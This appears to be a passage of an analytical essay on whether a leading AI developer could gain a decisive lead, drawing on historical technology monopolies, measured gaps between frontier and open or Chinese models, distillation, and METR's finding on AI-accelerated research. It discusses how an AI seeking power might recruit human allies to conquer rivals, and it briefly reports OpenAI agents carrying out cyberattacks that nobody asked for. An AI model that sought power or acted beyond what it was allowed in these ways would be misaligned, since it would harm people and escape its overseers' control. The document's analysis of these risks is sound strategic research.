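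By the 1970s and 1980s, first movers had on average only a few years before a rival entered, and in most industries a few years of progress is a small advantage. A dye-maker four years ahead, for example, has somewhat better dyes. But if AI research sped up enough, four years, or even one, might bring more progress than the whole twentieth century, and the leader might become able to coerce its rivals before the first good copy appeared. The record of ordinary firms does not rule this out, because none of them had a product that could improve so much in the time it took to copy.

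## Evidence from history on leading countries and guarded technologies

Unlike a firm, a government can ban exports, jail anyone who sells its secrets or bomb a rival's factories. The history of leading countries is therefore closer than the history of firms to the situation the lead claim describes. But there are only a few good cases, and historians still argue about most of them.

### Britain's bans on exporting machines and craftsmen

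In the late eighteenth century Britain led the world in cotton spinning and steam power, and Parliament tried hard to protect that lead. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists restrictive acts on textiles from 1695 to 1782. Acts of 1785 and 1786 extended the restrictions to the metal trades and to equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament added coal miners to the workers whom it was illegal to recruit for work abroad. Parliament had reason to worry, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, an article from ERIH, a European network of industrial heritage sites. John Holker, a Jacobite born near Manchester, spent several decades obtaining English tools and samples for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France.

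One of the most valuable secrets was Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machine, patented in 1769. The BBC's *Industrial espionage* recounts that laws of 1774 forbade textile workers to travel to America and banned taking textile machinery or plans out of England. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's methods, sailed for New York in 1789 without any drawings. Moses Brown, the Rhode Island merchant who hired him, already owned machines built on Arkwright's pattern, but nobody could get them to work properly. By the end of 1790, Slater was spinning cotton by water power.

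Britain's lead over America in this machine lasted about 21 years. Nearly all of that time passed before someone with the right experience arrived, and he then copied the machine in about a year.

The law did not much hinder emigrants. Jeremy quotes an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools. Customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, and he replied in comic verse that whoever demands an oath is responsible for it.

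In 1824 a House of Commons committee called the emigration laws "unjust and impolitic". According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the committee had heard that many British craftsmen were staying abroad because they wrongly believed they had broken the law by leaving. Laws meant to keep skilled workers in Britain were therefore also keeping some of them from returning. Parliament repealed the bans on emigration that year but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843. During those nineteen years, a craftsman who knew how to build a spinning machine could legally take that knowledge abroad, though exporting the machine itself was often illegal.

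British machine-makers objected to the export ban. In an 1826 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, one member described manufacturers who could not fill orders worth £20,000 while the most skilful men in their trade emigrated daily to build the same things abroad. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban had sacrificed machine-makers' interests. Davidson expects American AI companies to resist a ban on selling to foreigners, much as the British machine-makers did.

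It is hard to say how long the bans prolonged Britain's lead, since we can't observe a Britain without them, but they certainly didn't make it dominant. Even after the eightfold rise that Davidson cites, Britain produced only about a tenth of world output at its peak around 1870, and its share had fallen to about 3% by 2000.

### Five centuries of leading inventors

Britain's lead in invention was much larger than its lead in output. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to identify 54,079 technological innovations in English Wikipedia and record when and where each first worked. Britain's share of the world's innovations reached about half by 1800 and had fallen below a tenth by 1990. The United States overtook it around 1890 and eventually reached about seven tenths. An English-language encyclopedia might overcount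 innovations from English-speaking countries, but the economists compared their counts with patent data and found no strong bias of this kind.

Leadership in invention has lasted far longer than any particular secret. In the model Buera and colleagues fit to the data, about 99% of a country's unusual research productivity carries over from one decade to the next. If nothing else happened, roughly 90% of an advantage would remain after a century (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Britain fell behind anyway, though its institutions did not obviously decline. Its innovations per person grew only modestly after the Industrial Revolution, while America's kept rising for two centuries.

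When the leading country produced more innovations in one decade, incomes in other countries tended to grow faster in the next. The relationship was stronger after 1900, and weaker for the poorest quarter of countries. Something else could have driven both the innovation and the growth, but this correlation is what one would expect if technology spreads.

The model also gives a rate of spread. If φ is the chance that a country gains the use of a foreign idea in any one decade, then the chance that it can use an idea *k* decades old is

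1 − (1 − φ)ᵏ.

For Belgium, φ is about 0.94 for ideas from elsewhere in Europe and about 0.46 for American ideas, because the rate is roughly halved between continents. Belgian producers would therefore have a 46% chance of being able to use an American invention after ten years, and a 71% chance after twenty. These rates are averages over five hundred years, and Buera and colleagues acknowledge that holding them constant is restrictive.

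Using a foreign invention is easier than learning to invent at the same level. In most countries, finished technologies arrive faster than the insights that help researchers. So a follower country can become rich without threatening the leader's position as an inventor.

Japan, China and South Korea all bought foreign machinery and learned foreign methods. Between 1950 and 2000, income per head rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China, compared with about threefold in the United States, although neither Japan nor China produced many innovations for its size. South Korea, which was still very poor after the Korean War, grew even faster than Japan.

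But for much of this time the leader was helping. The United States wanted prosperous allies in Asia, so it opened its markets to Japan and South Korea and let its companies license technology to them. Even with this help, Japan took about four decades to approach American incomes. These cases are good evidence that followers can catch up when the leader allows it, but much weaker evidence that they can when the leader is determined to stop them.

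### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. This is the best-known case of a country having a weapon that no other country could match. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at the time that the Americans should threaten war, while they still could, to bring nuclear weapons under international control. A world authority with a monopoly on the bomb would have been a long step towards a singleton.

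In 1946 Congress tried to protect the American lead by banning the sharing of nuclear secrets with any other country, even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. But the government had already published an official account of the project in August 1945, which described in general terms which methods had worked. Hiroshima had also shown every physicist that a bomb was possible, which had been the most important uncertainty. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four.

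Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. By most estimates, this saved around a year or two. The Soviet Union had capable physicists who had started work during the war, and it still had to find uranium and build reactors, which spies could not supply. Its scientists also had their own lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951. Britain, with a much smaller economy and no stolen blueprints, tested a bomb in 1952, though it could draw on people who had worked at Los Alamos. Even without spying, the American monopoly would probably not have lasted much beyond the early 1950s.

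The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted, partly because the advantage was smaller than it looked. In 1946 the country had only about ten atomic bombs, and the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe. The monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

Restraint also mattered. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

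These two explanations have different implications for AI. If the main obstacle was a shortage of bombs and bombers, a leader that could build weapons much faster might not face it. If the main obstacle was conscience and public opinion, much depends on who controls the leading system. An elected president has to consider what voters will tolerate, but an AI acting on its own, or a small group that no longer needed soldiers or taxpayers, might not have to.

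### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

Today a leader would face rivals that have nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on anything Russia's leaders regard as vital. As long as second strikes remain secure, even a very large lead in AI would leave several states that nobody could safely conquer.

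Some theorists think that advanced AI could remove this protection by helping an attacker find hidden weapons, disrupt the systems that command them or intercept missiles. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt it, because an attack would have to succeed almost completely and the defender only needs to leave some doubt that it would. If a country has 100 separately hidden weapons and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A flaw that disabled many weapons at once would change this figure. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one survivor could be enough to make victory meaningless. An attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real target.

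Defenders can also respond, often with cheap measures such as decoys, so the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than they can adapt. Winter-Levy worries more about very fast progress, and about advances in analysing existing intelligence, because rivals might not notice these until too late. Big new networks of sensors or missile defences would be easier to see. He still expects some delays, even in the more worrying cases, because armed forces need time to test new methods and a mistake would have enormous consequences.

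That seems like a good reason to doubt a quick conquest. It is less reassuring if one side keeps improving for a long time, because the defenders' cheap countermeasures would have to keep working every year.

Nuclear deterrence prevents any one power from dictating to the rest, so the leader could not order them to stop competing. But it also bears on the supposed need for a singleton, because it is a form of the defensive advantage that Assadi lists as a way out of selection. A nuclear state that was really safe from attack could keep its festivals and long holidays, however small its share of world output.

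### Weapons that resist copying

The Soviet bomb suggests that leads in weapons are short, but Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this is no longer true. They compare two rising powers that each tried to match the leading weapon of its day.

In 1906 Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made every existing one obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had discouraged research on turbines and long-range guns. Germany still matched the new type within three to five years. German steelmakers and chemists could apply what they already knew to armour and shells, and six inches of German armour gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets fired with almost equal accuracy.

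China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and the American F-22 entered service in 2005. China grew faster than Imperial Germany had, could learn from a much more open world economy, and ran a large cyber-espionage programme. Yet according to Gilli and Gilli, its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22 after about twenty years.

Their explanation is complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Five hundred components form about 125,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 300,000 form about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to discover which ones do. Tolerances have shrunk too. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar.

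An imitator therefore needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity, the laboratories, tools and experienced staff without which stolen information is of little use. Soviet spies obtained details of how America made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit and belongs to whole organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so no single defector could explain it. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, it had few records of the process and almost all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

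Gilli and Gilli chose only two cases, both especially prominent weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that legal barriers, such as export controls and intellectual property law, may explain some of the delay. It adds that treaties against proliferation exist because technical difficulty alone does not stop some weapons from spreading. It also objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it can't make.

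A follower may also not need to copy the leader's technology to counter it. Gilli and Gilli acknowledge that countermeasures can cancel much of an innovation's benefit, though a country that wants to project power itself still needs the innovation. Preventing a singleton is much easier than becoming one. A country that could never build an F-22 might still build enough missiles to deter an invasion.

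### China and the machines that print advanced chips

The most impressive guarded technology today is probably extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the smallest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that they contain more than 100,000 components. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never managed to build a commercial EUV machine. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 but didn't reach commercial chip production until 2019.

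No customer in China has bought an EUV machine, partly because the United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block such sales. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes China's response, a secret programme to build its own. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen, some working under false names, finished a prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras record their work. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

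Outside experts are more doubtful. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially viable machine within ten years. In October 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that an early generation of ASML machines had 125 to 150 watts, measured later in the system, where output is lower, and that even this was far too little for mass production. China is behind even in older kinds of lithography. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's production at about five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

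An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's current position to ASML's in 2004. ASML took another fifteen years to reach commercial chips. At the same pace, China would get there in roughly 2041. If it needed only 70% of that time, the average for imitators in Mansfield's study of American products, it would get there in about 2037. Both dates are much later than the official target, though China has the advantage of knowing that the method works and may accept machines that no commercial buyer would want.

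ASML's lead has already lasted several years since the first commercial chips, and could easily last another ten. But ASML can't use it to dominate anyone, because it depends on the German firm Zeiss for its optics, and governments decide which countries may buy its best products. The technology is protected by its complexity, which also spreads control of it among many companies and states.

### Cortés, Pizarro and the speed of conquest

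In a few cases a lead did end in conquest. According to CNAS (2015), an American security think tank, the Maxim gun gave British forces a decisive advantage at the end of the nineteenth century over African peoples who had no machine guns. Britain's European rivals soon had machine guns too, so the weapon gave Britain no lasting advantage in Europe.

In a 2020 essay, Kokotajlo gave more weight to the Spanish conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Kokotajlo argued that a small group with better technology and more experience of conquest could take over a region of millions of people, and that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either.

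The usual objection is that the Spaniards did not conquer the Aztecs and Incas alone. They lost hundreds of men when the Aztecs drove them out of the capital in 1520, and they retook it with tens of thousands of local allies, especially the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs. By then, smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including its new ruler. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and the war between his sons had just ended when Pizarro arrived.

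Kokotajlo answers the objection about allies fairly well. They supplied most of the soldiers, but the Spaniards ended up ruling them as well, and an AI that wanted power could also recruit people who disliked its opponents. Disease is harder to dismiss. His essay includes Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal even though smallpox gave him no advantage there, but the large states of Asia survived for a long time afterwards. Without the epidemics, the Spaniards might have taken only a few coastal towns with their technology and cunning.

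How well indigenous peoples resisted Spanish conquest depended partly on whether they had time to copy Spanish ways of fighting. By 1536, when the Incas rebelled, some of them were using captured horses and guns, but Pizarro's men already held the centre of the empire. The Mapuche of southern Chile had more time, learned to fight on horseback, and kept most of their territory until the 1880s.

Even these leads did not end competition, because the conquerors still had rivals closer to home. Spain gained an enormous empire in America, but France, England and the Ottomans went on competing with it, and Spain did not win all the wars it funded with American silver.

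### Speed and ease of copying in AI

In most of these cases, followers learned a great deal from people who had worked for the leader. Slater had trained in an English mill, Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, and the engineers in Shenzhen came from ASML. The leads that lasted longest were narrow and needed the combined skill of thousands of people. Leaders that might have used force against a serious rival were short of weapons, reluctant, or afraid of retaliation. Conquest succeeded against peoples who could not copy the new weapons in time.

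AI could differ from nuclear weapons in how fast it lets the leader grow. The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years. In that time, an economy growing at 4% a year becomes 17% larger, but one that doubles every year becomes sixteen times as large. A leader growing that fast might still hesitate to use its advantage, but it would have time to build far more than a few bombs before the first rival caught up.

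Copying an AI model could also be faster than copying earlier technologies, because whoever steals a model's parameters gets its skill too. Nobody could carry the knowledge of 6,000 aircraft engineers out of a factory, and even Slater's spinning machine couldn't be built without his know-how. An AI company that kept its files also couldn't lose its technology the way the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

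But running a stolen copy takes chips, and the best chips come from machines that China has tried for years to imitate without success. Suppose a leader has ten million advanced chips and a rival with one million steals its model. The rival now has equally skilled AI workers but only a tenth as many. With ten times as many AI researchers, the leader might soon have a better model. *Engines of power*, an article on electricity as a precedent for military AI, describes a similar mismatch in Russia, which pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but lacked the electrical industry to exploit electrification fully.

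AI might also weaken the barrier that has protected complex machines. Gilli and Gilli argued in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition, a judgement that already looks dated. If AI systems can work out what experienced engineers know but can't write down, a follower with good models might build its own EUV machines in much less than fifteen years. The leader would have even more of this help, but it has already solved the problems the follower would be using AI to solve.

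## Measurements of the gap between leading AI developers and the rest

Lags between AI models are easier to measure than other countries' historical lags behind Britain or the United States, because anyone can give two models the same test. Researchers have mostly compared the best models available at a given date (the frontier) with open-weight models and Chinese models, two groups that overlap heavily. Most estimates put these groups three to ten months behind.

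### Turning test scores into months

To express a gap in months, researchers find the date on which a leading model first reached the follower's best score. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out.

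A gap calculated this way can change sharply from one day to the next. Moonshot's previous model, K2.5, scored 148.2, which the frontier had passed with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Measured by K2.5, the gap on 19 April was more than eight months, and a day later it was five. Epoch therefore averages the daily gap over a period.

The scores also have margins of error of several points. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamplings of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of them. By this lenient standard, the average gap between January and late May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's central estimate to be higher. The average difference in scores over the same period was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and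 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. More recent estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, gives about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months for cyber skills (October 2026). The first two estimates cover general ability and differ by only one month. The later ones cover single skills, so comparing them with the earlier estimates doesn't show that the gap steadily widened from three months to seven.

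### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) used 17 benchmarks, of which nine were public and eight at least partly private. They divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model (one whose parameters its owner keeps private) first reaching a step and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

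Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open models train on public test questions or tune their models to do well on them. Ihle and colleagues suspect the gap on real work is larger still, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more business customers to learn from. They also found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark. This is better evidence that the gap is widening than Epoch's list, because it compares like with like.

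The estimated gap of eight to ten months could be somewhat too high, for two reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly less well. OpenAI also paid for one of the private mathematics benchmarks and has access to most of its problems.

Test conditions also affect these measurements. A reader of the article quoted scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The benchmark's own organisers had given the two American models about 69% and 85%, so the different set-up changed their scores by about six points. Even if V4 Pro's official score had been close to 46%, the size of the gap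 would have depended on whether it was measured from the models of November 2025, which gives five months, or from those of summer 2025, which gives eight or nine.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had not really caught up, although some scores, taken at face value, made it appear to match American models released one to seven weeks earlier.

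All these methods can measure a gap only after a follower has closed it. If the leaders had pulled sharply ahead this autumn, nobody could measure how many months behind the followers were until one of them reached the level the leaders had in autumn.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Every public estimate measures the gap from a model's release, but the leading companies often use a model internally for months before that. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If a rival matched Mythos in December, the real gap would be ten months, but public estimates would put it at six.

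The real lead is therefore at least as large as the public figure, provided that followers hold their models back for less time than leaders do and the tests are otherwise fair. Chinese companies seem to release their models quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) starts from Epoch's estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and adds two months for unreleased models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

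| Estimate | Follower | Basis | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
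| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight models | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese models | Epoch's average plus unreleased models | About 9 |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models | Personal judgement | Rarely over 6–12 |

From the table, I estimate that the real lead over the best Chinese developers is seven to ten months, though I could be off by a good deal.

 That is a far shorter head start than the several years that followers needed in Mansfield's industries.

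### How followers keep up

ChinaTalk describes Chinese companies as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to meet less wind. It counts distillation as only one form of drafting. Followers can read about promising techniques, hire people who know them, or use efficiency gains that others have already proved. Spying and smuggled chips help them too. Followers can also save money by waiting, because a supplier may sell them training data or practice tasks for much less than a leading company paid a few months earlier.

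ChinaTalk summarises an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much distillation narrows the gap. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Judging by how ability has grown with computing power in the past, that alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's published experiments, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the measured one. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it by a little more.

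The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and other numbers would give the same gap. For example, a computing advantage worth 10 months and distillation worth 3 would also leave a gap of about 7 months.

Distillation is happening on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it reported a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to the frontier, which matters for any attempt to keep a lead because most AI research is software work.

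Open weights let people use models they could never train themselves. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. A company with a six-month lead in cyber skills may still have the best model for hacking, but it cannot prevent others from using capable ones.

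Staff movement seems to help China less than people often suppose. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87 of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still doing so in 2025. A few prominent people have gone back, including the head of Moonshot, but Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.

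### What holds followers back

Computing power is the largest obstacle to catching up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind the GLM models) combined. A company short of computing power has to choose among training models, running experiments and serving customers.

A follower needs much less computation to reach a level of capability that another developer has already reached. By Epoch's estimates, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which scored 147.4 in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a ninetieth as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher, at 148.2, six and a half months later. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used its chips unusually inefficiently. GPT-5, which scored 150.0, took about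 11 times as much computation as K2.5.

Chinese companies have found some impressive ways to save computation, but ChinaTalk doubts that being short of chips makes anyone more inventive. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and they can also adopt whatever the Chinese companies publish, just as Chinese companies copy them.

Export controls are meant to preserve the gap in computing power between the United States and China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, along with better protection against theft and distillation. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which lets it run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that electricity can't replace the chips and memory it lacks. Chinese companies can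 still rent computing power abroad, though according to ChinaTalk they may soon lose that option.

The leading companies have also begun to defend themselves against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full written reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

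These defences may not hold. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some of them sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software on a customer's own machine, the customer sees every file it edits and every test it runs. A rival can train on those actions and check the code by running it, without seeing the reasoning.

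If the defences did work, the institute's estimate implies the gap would slowly grow from about 7 months towards 13. That would be a large change for the companies concerned, but whether it would be decisive depends on how much happens in 13 months.

### Changes of leader among American companies

The leader's closest rivals are other American companies, which can buy the same chips. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the company with the top score in Epoch's index changed six times. xAI overtook OpenAI in July with Grok 4, and OpenAI regained the lead in August with GPT-5. The lead then passed to Google in November (Gemini 3 Pro), OpenAI in December (GPT-5.2), Google in February (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and OpenAI in March (GPT-5.4 Pro). GPT-5 held the top score for just over three months, while Google's two leads lasted about three weeks and two weeks.

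Some of these changes may be noise. Grok 4 beat OpenAI's previous model by less than 0.2 points, and GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by less than 0.3. But if the order of the top companies depends on measurement error, none of them has much of a lead.

Anthropic never tops this list, but from February 2026 it was holding back a model, Mythos. It may therefore have had the best model in the spring, when it was third in the public rankings. By September, Karpf described Anthropic as the company winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch them (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). But in November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents.

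So far, leads among the top American companies have been short, and no company has used one to hold the others back. This record could mislead, because it comes from a period when people did most of the research, and the argument for a single winner has always been about what happens when machines do it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between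 March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

In the central measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

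METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. On a simple reading of that estimate, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI assistance, rather than at twice the old rate.

Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The company as a whole is nowhere near 12 times as fast. People may overrate how much the tools help them, and a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for chips to run the experiment. But METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck to further acceleration. In its separate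 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could miss the change in pace and see only a single jump at Mythos.

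Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given others a roadmap. Withholding this evidence is the hoarding that Kokotajlo's model assumes, and it makes METR's conclusions hard for anyone else to check.

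A lead measured in calendar time shrinks when everyone's research speeds up equally, as Kokotajlo came to accept, but it can grow if the leader's research speeds up more. Suppose a leader is ahead by three months of progress at the original pace, and neither developer copies the other. If the leader now works 1.9 times as fast as before and the follower 1.4 times as fast, the follower starts 2.1 months behind. After a year, the lead has grown by another six months of progress at the original pace, and the follower is 6.4 months behind.

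The lead claim therefore depends on the difference in speed between companies, and METR studied only one of them. OpenAI expects to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and a Google manager said in September that there were early signs of its systems improving themselves. If all three are accelerating together, progress gets faster but no company pulls ahead. A company that keeps its best models to itself has some chance of pulling ahead, because its rivals cannot distill them or use them for their own research.

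A constant gap in months also represents more progress than it used to. If the frontier now moves twice as fast as it did in 2024, nine months of progress now equals eighteen months then. That is still far less than the thirty years of industrial progress that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive, but several more doublings of speed would bring it much closer.

### The dispute over pacing

People in the industry have begun to ask for a slowdown. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) describes an open letter from mid-2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support ways of deliberately "pacing" automated AI research. Amodei (2026) adopted the term in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it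 was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

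The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind said they supported the plan. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

A second essay followed on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei wants Congress to consider a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished three internal models in about four months, so such a wait could slow the cycle considerably. Researchers could keep working with the previous model meanwhile.

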